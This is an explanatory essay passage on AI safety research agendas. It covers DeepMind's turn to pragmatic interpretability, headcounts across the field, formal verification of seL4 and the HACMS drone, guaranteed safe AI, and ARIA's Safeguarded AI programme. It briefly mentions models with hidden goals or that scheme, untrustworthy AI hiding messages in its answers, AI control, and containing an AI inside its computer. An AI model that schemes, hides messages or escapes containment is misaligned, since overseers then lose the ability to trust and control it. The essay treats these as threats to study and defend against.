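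The team's disappointment was based on results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features that a person can understand. Researchers mostly judged these by how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget things also went poorly. In the Sonnet case, sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. They were good at finding things that nobody was looking for, including a model's hidden goal, but the team thought this didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

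Those results would count against sparse autoencoders however far away AGI was. They are weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability as a whole, since sparse autoencoders were only one way of attempting it. But the team also pointed to more general obstacles. For example, networks store many concepts on top of one another, and when a researcher disables one component, others can compensate and mask its effect.

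In the post, the team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It would prefer projects with frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks they produce more progress for the same effort. It also thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to make work that pays off by then particularly valuable. The team believes either reason alone would justify some of the new approach. If so, it would still have pivoted had it expected AGI later, although perhaps less urgently.

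The preference for frequent tests still works against slow research. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. It uses this point to decide whether to continue, not as a strict deadline, and allows more time for research that naturally takes longer. But a project that can't produce a testable result for three years will look the same at every check until then, whether or not it will succeed. DeepMind also wants to judge ambitious interpretability by its success on practical tasks. Slow research will often fail that test before it is finished, even if it is on course.

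The team admitted that it couldn't rule out success for more ambitious goals, given time and investment. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needed, but agreed that some people should do it. They argued that the next researcher to join should probably be pragmatic, but didn't argue that everyone else should stop. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, because they had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. Nanda seems more pessimistic than the team was in the post. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

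An interpretability team inside Google denied that it has to show it is useful, though a sceptic might suspect otherwise. The team pointed out that several people outside the AI companies had argued for much the same approach.

### Should research have to pay off within ten years?

The best-known objection to the DeepMind post came in the comments from Richard Ngo, who debated the difficulty of alignment at length with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo argued that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

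Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whom the post thanks for many of its ideas, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from "marginalist" approaches, which make things somewhat better without solving the whole problem. Anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed against AI risk should therefore usually prefer them.

Neither argument is very strong as it stands. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity paid off, and a fair test would also include the people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. Even if most progress is incremental, as Shah argues, most researchers already do incremental work, so the next person might still achieve more by attempting something fundamental.

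The two disagreed less than their first comments suggested. Ngo explained that he was mostly criticising other parts of AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or producing alarming demonstrations, which he thought mainly served to persuade politicians and company leaders. He distinguished this work from engineering that makes models safer, and from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science, and thought that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of the field that were robustly good. He worried that DeepMind's pivot would turn a scientific project into engineering, and perhaps eventually into persuasion. He also regretted having written that everyone seemed to have given up.

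Shah still thought engineering could prevent a catastrophe, for instance by monitoring what models write as they reason, even if nobody could be certain in advance that it would work. He was puzzled that Ngo doubted this while putting the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah argued that if the outcome could go either way, many ordinary things should improve the odds. This disagreement, like the one over how much weight to give early arrival, depends on whether partial work helps.

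Another commenter doubted that curiosity was a safe guide, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

### Who still pursues ambitious interpretability?

A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal opinion. He gave two reasons to want a full understanding of models. With it, researchers can tell apart explanations that look identical from outside, such as whether a model is scheming or only appears to be. It should also stay useful for longer, because AGI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safeguard works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

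Gao thought the work was going better than its reputation suggested. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. One difference is that his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao hoped the next few years might bring a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018, though every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding he could think of.

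One would expect this from a slow agenda whether or not it will eventually succeed. Gao himself wrote that full understanding might be impossible. One commenter was sure it was, because no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted most of the projects to continue. Another suggested calling research "promising" if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now.

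OpenAI is not alone. Anthropic has a method called circuit tracing, which gives up some rigour so that it can work on the largest models. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* commits that company to finding the underlying science of how neural networks represent information. Work has continued in 2026, too. Among the posts that link to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* are one from January about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain unexplained, and one from June about a workshop on using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. (Leading language models have many billions of parameters, which gives some idea of the distance left.)

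The two approaches may also be hard to combine. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, looks for an approach that keeps the strengths of both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that researchers have to commit to some extent either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. DeepMind's pivot took one of the strongest teams out of ambitious interpretability, but other well-funded groups still work on it.

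### How many people work on each agenda?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that, across the whole field, technical AI safety research grew from the equivalent of about 300 full-time people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Non-technical work such as policy and advocacy grew faster, from about 100 people to 500, so the technical share of the field fell from 75% to about 55%.

The same thing can happen to a single agenda. If 18 people worked on agent foundations in both 2022 and 2025, their share of technical research would have halved, from 6% to 3%, without anyone leaving. Premature abandonment requires someone to have stopped working on the agenda, but a falling share like this may mean only that newcomers preferred other subjects.

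The number of people working on agent foundations also seems to have fallen. The growth analysis lists four organisations with 18 people, ten of them at MIRI. It treats MIRI's research as closed in 2024, which leaves eight people, or just over 1% of technical researchers. But the list mainly covers organisations, so it is likely to miss former MIRI staff who carried on alone with small grants. The true fall is probably smaller than ten.

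Interpretability has been growing. The analysis puts about 120 people in this category, a fifth of the technical total, and 57 of them work at six organisations founded in 2024. But it gives each organisation only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability and all 30 of DeepMind's as miscellaneous, so DeepMind's pivot would not change the figures.

The annual surveys sort the work by agenda instead. The first, in 2023, had already noted a turn from alignment towards "control", which means safeguards that should work even if an AI is trying to get round them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) found that this had continued, and gave these estimates:

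| Agenda | Full-time researchers in 2024 | Publicly announced funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | 1,000+ | Not available |
| Testing models' abilities and tendencies | 100+ | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars |
| General interpretability | 100+ | Millions of dollars |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–50 | Over $10 million |
| Control | 9 | $6.4 million |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 3 | $123,000 |

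Most people were doing fast work, as one would expect in a field where AI companies employ many of the researchers. But funding for slow agendas varied widely. Guaranteed safe AI, one of the slowest, was among the better funded. It had more announced funding than control, partly because the British government was paying for some of it, while the learning-theoretic agenda had about $41,000 per researcher. Short timelines were therefore probably not depriving all slow research of funding, and having a sponsor with its own reasons for patience seems to matter a great deal.

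These numbers are much too rough to show trends. The 2024 survey was written by people who were not specialists in most of its subjects and who spent about an hour on each entry. An agenda listed at 10–50 people could lose 80% of them, or grow fivefold, and stay in the same range. The estimate for training-based work went from "1000+" in 2024 to more than 500 in the 2025 survey by Arb Research, but both figures are minimums, so this doesn't mean that half of the researchers left. The growth analysis and the 2024 survey also disagree widely. The growth analysis counts one person under provably safe AI, at the British funding agency ARIA, while the 2024 survey lists 10 to 50 people working on guaranteed safe AI.

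Counts of published work are a little more informative about interpretability. The 2025 survey lists 33 outputs on reverse-engineering networks and 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, but only three on pragmatic interpretability. Researchers had clearly not abandoned ambitious interpretability by then. But papers reflect decisions made a year or so earlier, and DeepMind announced its pivot only in December, so any effect would appear in 2026 or later.

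The totals are uncertain too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* makes what it calls an intuitive guess from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. It also assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which inflates the totals for early years. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 researchers, where the model gave about 50. Another noticed that estimates for past years kept rising as overlooked people were added, and suggested that the true current number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 rather than 600.

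Even perfect headcounts wouldn't show why people chose their subjects. Fast work could have grown because researchers expected AGI soon, but also because AI companies were hiring, because better models made experiments easier, or because a student can publish a test of a new model within months. All of these causes favour fast work at the same time. In 2024, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours made AI governance their top recommendation, replacing technical safety, which had been first for four years. Headcounts wouldn't distinguish a graduate who followed that advice from one who made the same choice because a forecast alarmed them.

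Separating the causes would require following individual researchers and recording their beliefs about AI timelines before they changed subject. MIRI's 2023 poll comes closest, but MIRI ran it three years after starting to cut back its research.

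## What can formal verification guarantee, and why has it been slow?

Formal verification is decades older than the field of AI safety, so it has a much longer record of costs and results than other slow agendas. Engineers have proved that a compiler, an operating-system kernel and parts of a helicopter's software meet their specifications. Nobody has proved anything comparable about how a powerful AI will behave in the world.

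### A proof about a small program

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient painkiller on request, up to a fixed daily limit. The code that decides each dose could be this short:

```
room = limit - given
if requested <= room: deliver requested
otherwise: deliver room
```

Here `given` is the amount the patient has already received that day. Each quantity is a whole number from 0 to about 4.3 billion, the range of a 32-bit number.

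The specification needs a safety rule that the day's total is at most the limit after every dose. A pump that never delivered anything would satisfy that rule, so the specification also needs a delivery rule that the patient gets the full amount requested if it fits within the limit.

The proof assumes that `given` is no more than `limit` beforehand, so `room` can't be negative. It then takes two cases:

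- If the request is no bigger than `room`, the pump delivers all of it. The new total is at most `given` + `room`, which equals the limit, so both rules hold.
- If the request is bigger than `room`, the pump delivers `room` and the total is exactly the limit. The request didn't fit, so the delivery rule doesn't apply.

Every possible request falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers them all. The new total is again at most the limit, so the assumption still holds when the next request arrives. If the count starts at zero each morning, the total stays within the limit no matter how many times the patient presses the button. Logicians call a fact like this, true at the start and preserved by every step, an invariant.

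Testing can't match that coverage. With one fixed limit, the two inputs still have about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them. Suppose the programmer had written `if given + requested <= limit` instead. It looks equivalent, but a 32-bit sum that passes the maximum starts again from zero. If the patient has had 5 units and a fault sends a request for 4,294,967,295, the computer calculates a total of 4 and the pump delivers everything it has. Tests with ordinary doses would all pass, but a proof would fail at the step that treats the computer's sum as the true one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a proof covers even the unusual cases that nobody thought to test.

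A proof assistant breaks a proof into tiny steps and checks each one against a short list of logical rules. The part that does the final check is small enough for experts to examine closely, and if it is correct, mistakes elsewhere cannot make it accept an invalid proof. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable source, including an AI.

But the checker can't test whether anyone has proved the right thing. The limit may be wrong for this patient, or the motor may deliver twice what the software orders. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a researcher who broke into his own insulin pump wirelessly in 2011 and showed that he could make it give wrong doses. The proof above wouldn't rule out such an attack, because it assumes that nobody tampers with `limit` or `given`.

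### The 1979 attack on program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on program proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it. Even then, a proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that program verification was "bound to fail". They also thought that real programs change too often, and that their specifications are too complicated, for verification to be worth the effort.

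Some readers were delighted by the article. Pomerantz (1979), in *Letter to the Editor*, thanked the journal on behalf of business computing for explaining why he shouldn't look for correctness proofs, and called it the first article he had enjoyed there since 1973. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, also wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later commented that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, because it compared sensible engineers who ignored verification with verification's most naive supporters, of whom he admitted there were quite a few.

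Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has claimed that the article set computer science back by decades. One article probably doesn't deserve that much blame, since verification was already very hard. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years trying to verify an operating system and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. The tools later improved greatly. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment that ran old and new logic-solving programs on the same 2011 computer. The best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

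Demand for formal verification was also weak. Advocates had warned that large software would become unusable without proofs, but it didn't. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, asked why twenty years of such predictions had been wrong. John D. Cook, who writes about mathematics and software, notes that one could have asked the same question twenty years later.

Verification did continue, especially in chip design, where mistakes are expensive to fix after manufacture. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton reports that when Harry Lewis was editing a book of classic papers, a colleague wanted the 1979 article left out because it overreached polemically. Lewis noted that hardware designers now use verification widely. Paulson, a leading developer of proof assistants, lists Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies where verification has an essential role.

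The argument about unreadable proofs has held up poorly because computers can check proofs, and have checked one of the four-colour theorem. The worries about changing programs and complicated specifications have held up better.

### What it cost to verify seL4

A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that must run with full control of the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel designed to keep programs from interfering with one another. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code behaves only as its specification allows. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

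| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the top-level specification | 0.3 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving seL4 itself correct | 11 |

The proof took five times as long as writing the kernel, even without counting the work on the tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years, since the tools now existed.

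The four months spent on seL4's specification produced only its first version. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to a more detailed design. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Most of the effort in that stage went into invariants like the pump's daily total, but seL4 needed more than 150 of them, and many depended on one another.

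The next stage, on the C code, uncovered 144 defects. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had already found 16. Those projects weren't a serious testing campaign, so the two counts don't measure how much better proof is than testing. Many of the 144 defects were simple typos that could still crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

Changes could require a lot of new proof work, as De Millo and colleagues had predicted. The team designed and built one small new feature in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and verifying it again took about a person-year.

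The seL4 project reports no case since 2009 of verified code departing from its specification. It has found defects in the unverified parts, including start-up code and assumptions about hardware, so a lack of searching alone doesn't explain the absence of defects in the verified code.

seL4 was also unusually hard. By Fisher and colleagues' figures it took 13 person-years, while CompCert, a verified compiler good enough for commercial use, took three. They suggest that this is partly because correct behaviour is much easier to define for a compiler: the translated program must do what the original did. A compiler also works in separate passes, which people can verify one at a time, while everything in a kernel affects everything else.

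More people could therefore have sped up much of this work, but there weren't many to hire. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Companies had little reason to train more, because verification delayed their products and the law rarely made them pay for the damage their bugs caused.

### Verified software on a drone

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. At the start of its HACMS programme, professional hackers had six weeks to break into several vehicles. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by disconnecting its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands.

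Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it would ignore any message without the right credentials and that it had none of the memory errors that many attacks rely on. The hackers had another six weeks and all the source code, but failed to break in.

For the next test, the researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight controls. This time they gave the hackers full control of the camera's part of the system. The hackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but couldn't affect its flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes a similar attack on a Boeing helicopter in February 2017, during which the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls. Air Force Magazine reported in 2021 that DARPA had invited hackers at a convention to take over the quadcopter,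 and none of them could.

The HACMS researchers got these results without verifying everything. Much of the new code came with a proof that it wouldn't corrupt memory, not that it always did the right thing. The tests also excluded radio jamming and attacks by anyone with physical access to the quadcopter, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked. Nobody proved that the helicopter wouldn't crash, because such a proof would have required a mathematical model of wind, engines and birds.

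### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI proposal would require something closer to that account. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that developers should have to show that it does. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about;
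- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Imagine that an AI now chooses the doses for the hospital pump. The world model would describe how the drug affects breathing, and the specification might set a minimum breathing rate. The AI would submit a plan, and the pump would follow it only with a valid proof that

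P(breathing falls below the minimum | plan, m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

M contains every way the world model allows the patient's body to respond, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. That risk doesn't have to be zero, as Martinez Suñe pointed out to a critic who thought the proposal promised perfect safety.

The proof is about the plan, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds a simpler backup controller that takes over if the patient's readings depart from the world model. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still rescue the patient after the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the whole treatment is safe. For some tasks, the system could also demand a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. An untrustworthy AI then couldn't hide a message in its choice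 of answer, since it could only give that answer or refuse.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann was replying mainly to Andrew Dickson, who published a long critique in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof didn't cover the landing or even rule out a faulty transistor. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

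Ammann replied that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it rules out really is impossible. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be completely reliable without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggested, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, they could conclude that it is safe without simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback she accepted.

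This is a good answer to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but the test still depends on predicting reliably how proteins interact. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that proposals of this sort required something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, said he had a simpler idea in mind, in which a safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would only have to show that a DNA-making machine can't produce anything else. That seems far more achievable, because the board has to decide what is dangerous, which leaves the proof to deal mostly with a machine.

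### Can anyone specify harm?

Even a perfect world model would be useless without a definition of harm. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a rule against false statements wouldn't be enough because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. A commenter asked Ammann how she would specify that an AI mustn't exploit human psychology.

Ammann recommends the approach for areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains, because a specification there can list the states to avoid and needn't capture everything people value. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended. She also sees it as a way to contain an AI that would be dangerous to deal with directly, not as a way to give it good goals.

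Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, but declined to be a co-author. He complained that its supporters talk about narrow, well-understood areas when asked whether it is feasible, but about the dangers of AI in general when explaining why it matters. His complaint seems to me too broad to settle the question, but it identifies a real gap between the areas where the method looks most practical and the ones that worry people most.

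### How far can anyone trust the assumptions?

A safety proof also has to match the actual machine being used. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA-making machine with a safety proof could know that it has the same circuits as the machine in the proof, with no defects or hidden additions. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need hardware they could trust not to have been tampered with.

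Evidence from compilers supports both sides. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in the verified compiler CompCert, all in an unverified component or the description of the hardware, which the proof didn't cover. The proof's assumptions did fail, but engineers knew where to look because they knew what the assumptions were.

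Hatfield-Dodds argued that monitoring an AI for surprises would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. But the seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every code change, partly to check the assumptions behind its proofs. His argument is a stronger objection to the word "guaranteed", which one supporter of the approach also thought misleading.

He also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and had projects under way through the British funder ARIA. That was a reasonable defence in early 2025, but a research plan is still much weaker evidence than a helicopter that survived an attack.

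### Verifying software and verifying an AI's behaviour

seL4 and HACMS show that people can verify important software, including software that an AI writes. They provide much less support for the idea that people can verify what a powerful AI will do to the world, because both projects left most of the world out of their proofs.

Software verification has been slow mainly for lack of labour. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes proofs about software systems as shallow but broad, meaning that they need little deep mathematics but a great many tedious steps. AI is now good at such steps, and Helwer notes that companies offer to generate proofs automatically, with a decent chance of success. Someone still has to write the specification and connect the verified pieces. Galois, which sells verification and so has a commercial interest in solving the problem,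 complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that verified systems remain mostly isolated from one another.

Verifying an AI's behaviour is slow mainly because researchers lack the ideas they need. More people writing proofs couldn't show that a chatbot never manipulates its users until someone had defined manipulation precisely and modelled how people respond to what they read. An AI that runs an electricity grid is easier to verify because engineers already know most of the physics and can state many of the limits the grid must stay within. Ammann expects AI to help people write world models and specifications as well as proofs, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft specification allows. Dickson doubts that this help will come before the AI systems that people need protection from.

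Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Some commenters on Ammann's reply thought the two were more closely connected, because better computer security would make it harder for a hostile government to steal a powerful model. A verified kernel could also help keep an AI inside the computer it runs on, though people would still have to decide which of the AI's answers were safe to use.

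## Did faster AI progress starve formal verification or help it?

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme to develop the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would train AI systems with safety proofs, because ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected, and moved the money into verification tools. By late 2026, AI was writing proofs on a scale that no human team could match. Faster AI progress has helped software verification a great deal, but the attempt to verify how AI itself behaves has lost funding and part of its original purpose.

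### ARIA's 2024 plan

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would predict the effects of another AI's actions and let it act only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would do much of the work. For an electricity grid, for example, they would help experts write a mathematical model, then search for proofs about it and help train a controller that was easy to verify.

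Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt:

- **Scaffolding** would answer the claim that nobody can define safety in the real world mathematically. Researchers would build a language and tools with which experts who weren't mathematicians could write models and specifications, plus a program to check proofs about them.
- **Machine learning** would answer the claim that an AI trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete. A new team would train a controller with proven limits on its risk, and show in simulation that it did better than controllers without them.
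- **Applications** would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system, by getting an organisation to put one into service.

He also hoped the results would make international cooperation possible. He guessed that people expected this route to powerful AI to take 30 years of research and earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. Given those figures, governments and companies had no reason to agree to it. If a successful programme changed the figures to 13 years and 6%, agreement could become a rational choice under his simplified model.

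Thirteen years from 2024 is 2037, one year before Ord's median for transformative AI but seven years after Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts. Someone with Kokotajlo's timelines would expect the research to be ready in time only if the main developers agreed to wait for it. The plan resembled MIRI's in that it included a way to get the extra time it might need.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning award

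ARIA intended to give all £18m of its machine-learning funding to one non-profit organisation, which would work in a secure facility from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025 and was due to close on 1 October. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare bids. Applicants could write up to 50 pages, most of them about governance, security and finance, and had to find at least £3.6m from other sources. They were also asked to predict how much progress they would make, allowing for the fact that AI would be improving anyway.

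Shortly before the closing date, ARIA abandoned the competition. It explained the decision on 28 November in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He had come to think ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would arrive soon "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but quickly agreed.

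Dalrymple dropped the work because he expected AI companies to do it anyway, which would make a public grant for it poor value, not because there was too little time to finish it. He cited short timelines when he explained what he wanted to do instead. His leading idea was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now rely on. He chose computer security and similar applications because AI might change society sooner, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and because people would need better ways to oversee AI systems that did long research tasks by themselves.

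The "by default" argument was good for proof writing, as the next year showed, but weaker for the rest of what ARIA had wanted to fund. The call required an organisation with an independent board, strong security and a mission to serve humanity, and better commercial models don't create one. Dalrymple said he expected to choose none of the applicants because the work had become less valuable, but it is unclear how strong they were, and a weak field would also have made stopping easier.

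### Which application work did ARIA cancel?

The applications area also had two stages. ARIA set aside £5.4m for about ten teams in the first and planned to spend £8.4m on the second. Under the 2025 timetable, ARIA would choose two to four subjects in July 2026, and teams would deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027.

According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled the second stage but let every first-stage project finish and considered extending a few. The second stage would have turned some of these projects into working systems for physical industries. One first-stage team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

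ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but said that fast progress had falsified this hypothesis. This mattered because the applications were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than letting anyone chat with a general-purpose model, which would reduce the risk only if people couldn't easily get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. ARIA's reason therefore had little to do with whether the research was going well.

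Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, added a related reason in the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She wrote that a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is still due to end in 2027.

ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20m to fund three to six "blue teams" to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and one "red team" to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, compared with the two years the machine-learning organisation would have had. In each cycle, the blue teams build and verify software for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target.

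### What grew and what shrank

| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, tools and social questions | About £21m in the first calls | A further £18m and a wider range of uses |
| Machine-learning organisation | £18m | Nothing |
| First-stage applications | £5.4m | Existing projects run to completion |
| Second-stage applications in physical industries | £8.4m | Nothing |
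| Cybersecurity applications | No separate call | £20m |

The £21m combines three calls advertised by Innovate UK Business Connect: £14.2m for building the tools and ways for people to use them, up to £3.5m for the first year of theory, and £3.4m for work on the social side. The advertised amounts can't all have been spent in full, because adding the extra £18m, the first-stage applications and the cybersecurity call brings the total to £64.5m, £5.5m more than the programme's whole budget.

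The two cancelled items total £26.4m, or 45% of the budget. All of it was meant for training AI systems with safety guarantees and using them in physical industries. ARIA gave up most of its planned work on that problem but did not cut spending on formal verification. It also kept its slowest research, the theory team's search for one mathematical framework that can describe many kinds of systems, including those that contain neural networks. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this framework to the relational model of 1970, which underlies much of today's database software.

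### How much cheaper have proofs become?

When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at writing proofs for a proof assistant. It could complete many difficult steps alone, but it needed an expert to act as its project manager. In July 2025, Category Labs still did one such proof by hand, taking four person-weeks to show that any transaction its blockchain accepted would be able to pay its fees. The company later wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, though this was a guess.

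Benchmark scores also rose quickly. The cybersecurity call cites a 2025 test in which AI models were given 12,504 specifications and had to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but only 27% in Lean, where they had to write out more of the proof.

A harder benchmark, CLEVER, gives an AI English descriptions of 161 small programs. For each one, the AI has to write a specification, prove that it is equivalent to one written by a human, then write the program and prove that it is correct. The best systems in the original test completed one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried three newer AI agents, and the best completed 59. The original test allowed only ten minutes, so the conditions weren't the same,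 but the improvement is still large. Many of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark, and the best agent succeeded on 96% of the problems that were sound.

Results on real software followed in October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, so a compiler couldn't introduce errors after the proof. According to OpenNET's report (2026), the proofs show that the programs don't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the proof of seL4, and writing them exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

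The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the achievement in one way, because most of the new proofs, unlike seL4's, show only that a program doesn't misuse memory. Anthropic's system automatically generated the specifications from existing test programs that fed the libraries random inputs, so nobody had to define what each library was supposed to do. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

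Mathematics offers the best comparison with human speed. In 2024, mathematicians started a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which they expected to take years. Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had finished one in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after switching to a system that recorded which theorems depended on which, so that many agents could work in parallel. This suggests that much of the work had been slow because too few people were doing it, and that far fewer steps had to happen in order than the human timetable implied.

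Faster AI progress has also increased the demand for verified software. Companies once had little reason to pay for it, but they have more now that AI can find security holes cheaply. According to the cybersecurity call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that AI has made formal verification mainstream within a year, citing a sharp rise in the number of start-ups.

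In software, short timelines did not starve formal verification. ARIA increased its spending because it expected faster AI progress, and AI companies began doing the work themselves. Verified software may still be scarce where it matters most, because a proof is no use until somebody adopts the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier separate from cost and missing tools, and AI won't necessarily remove it.

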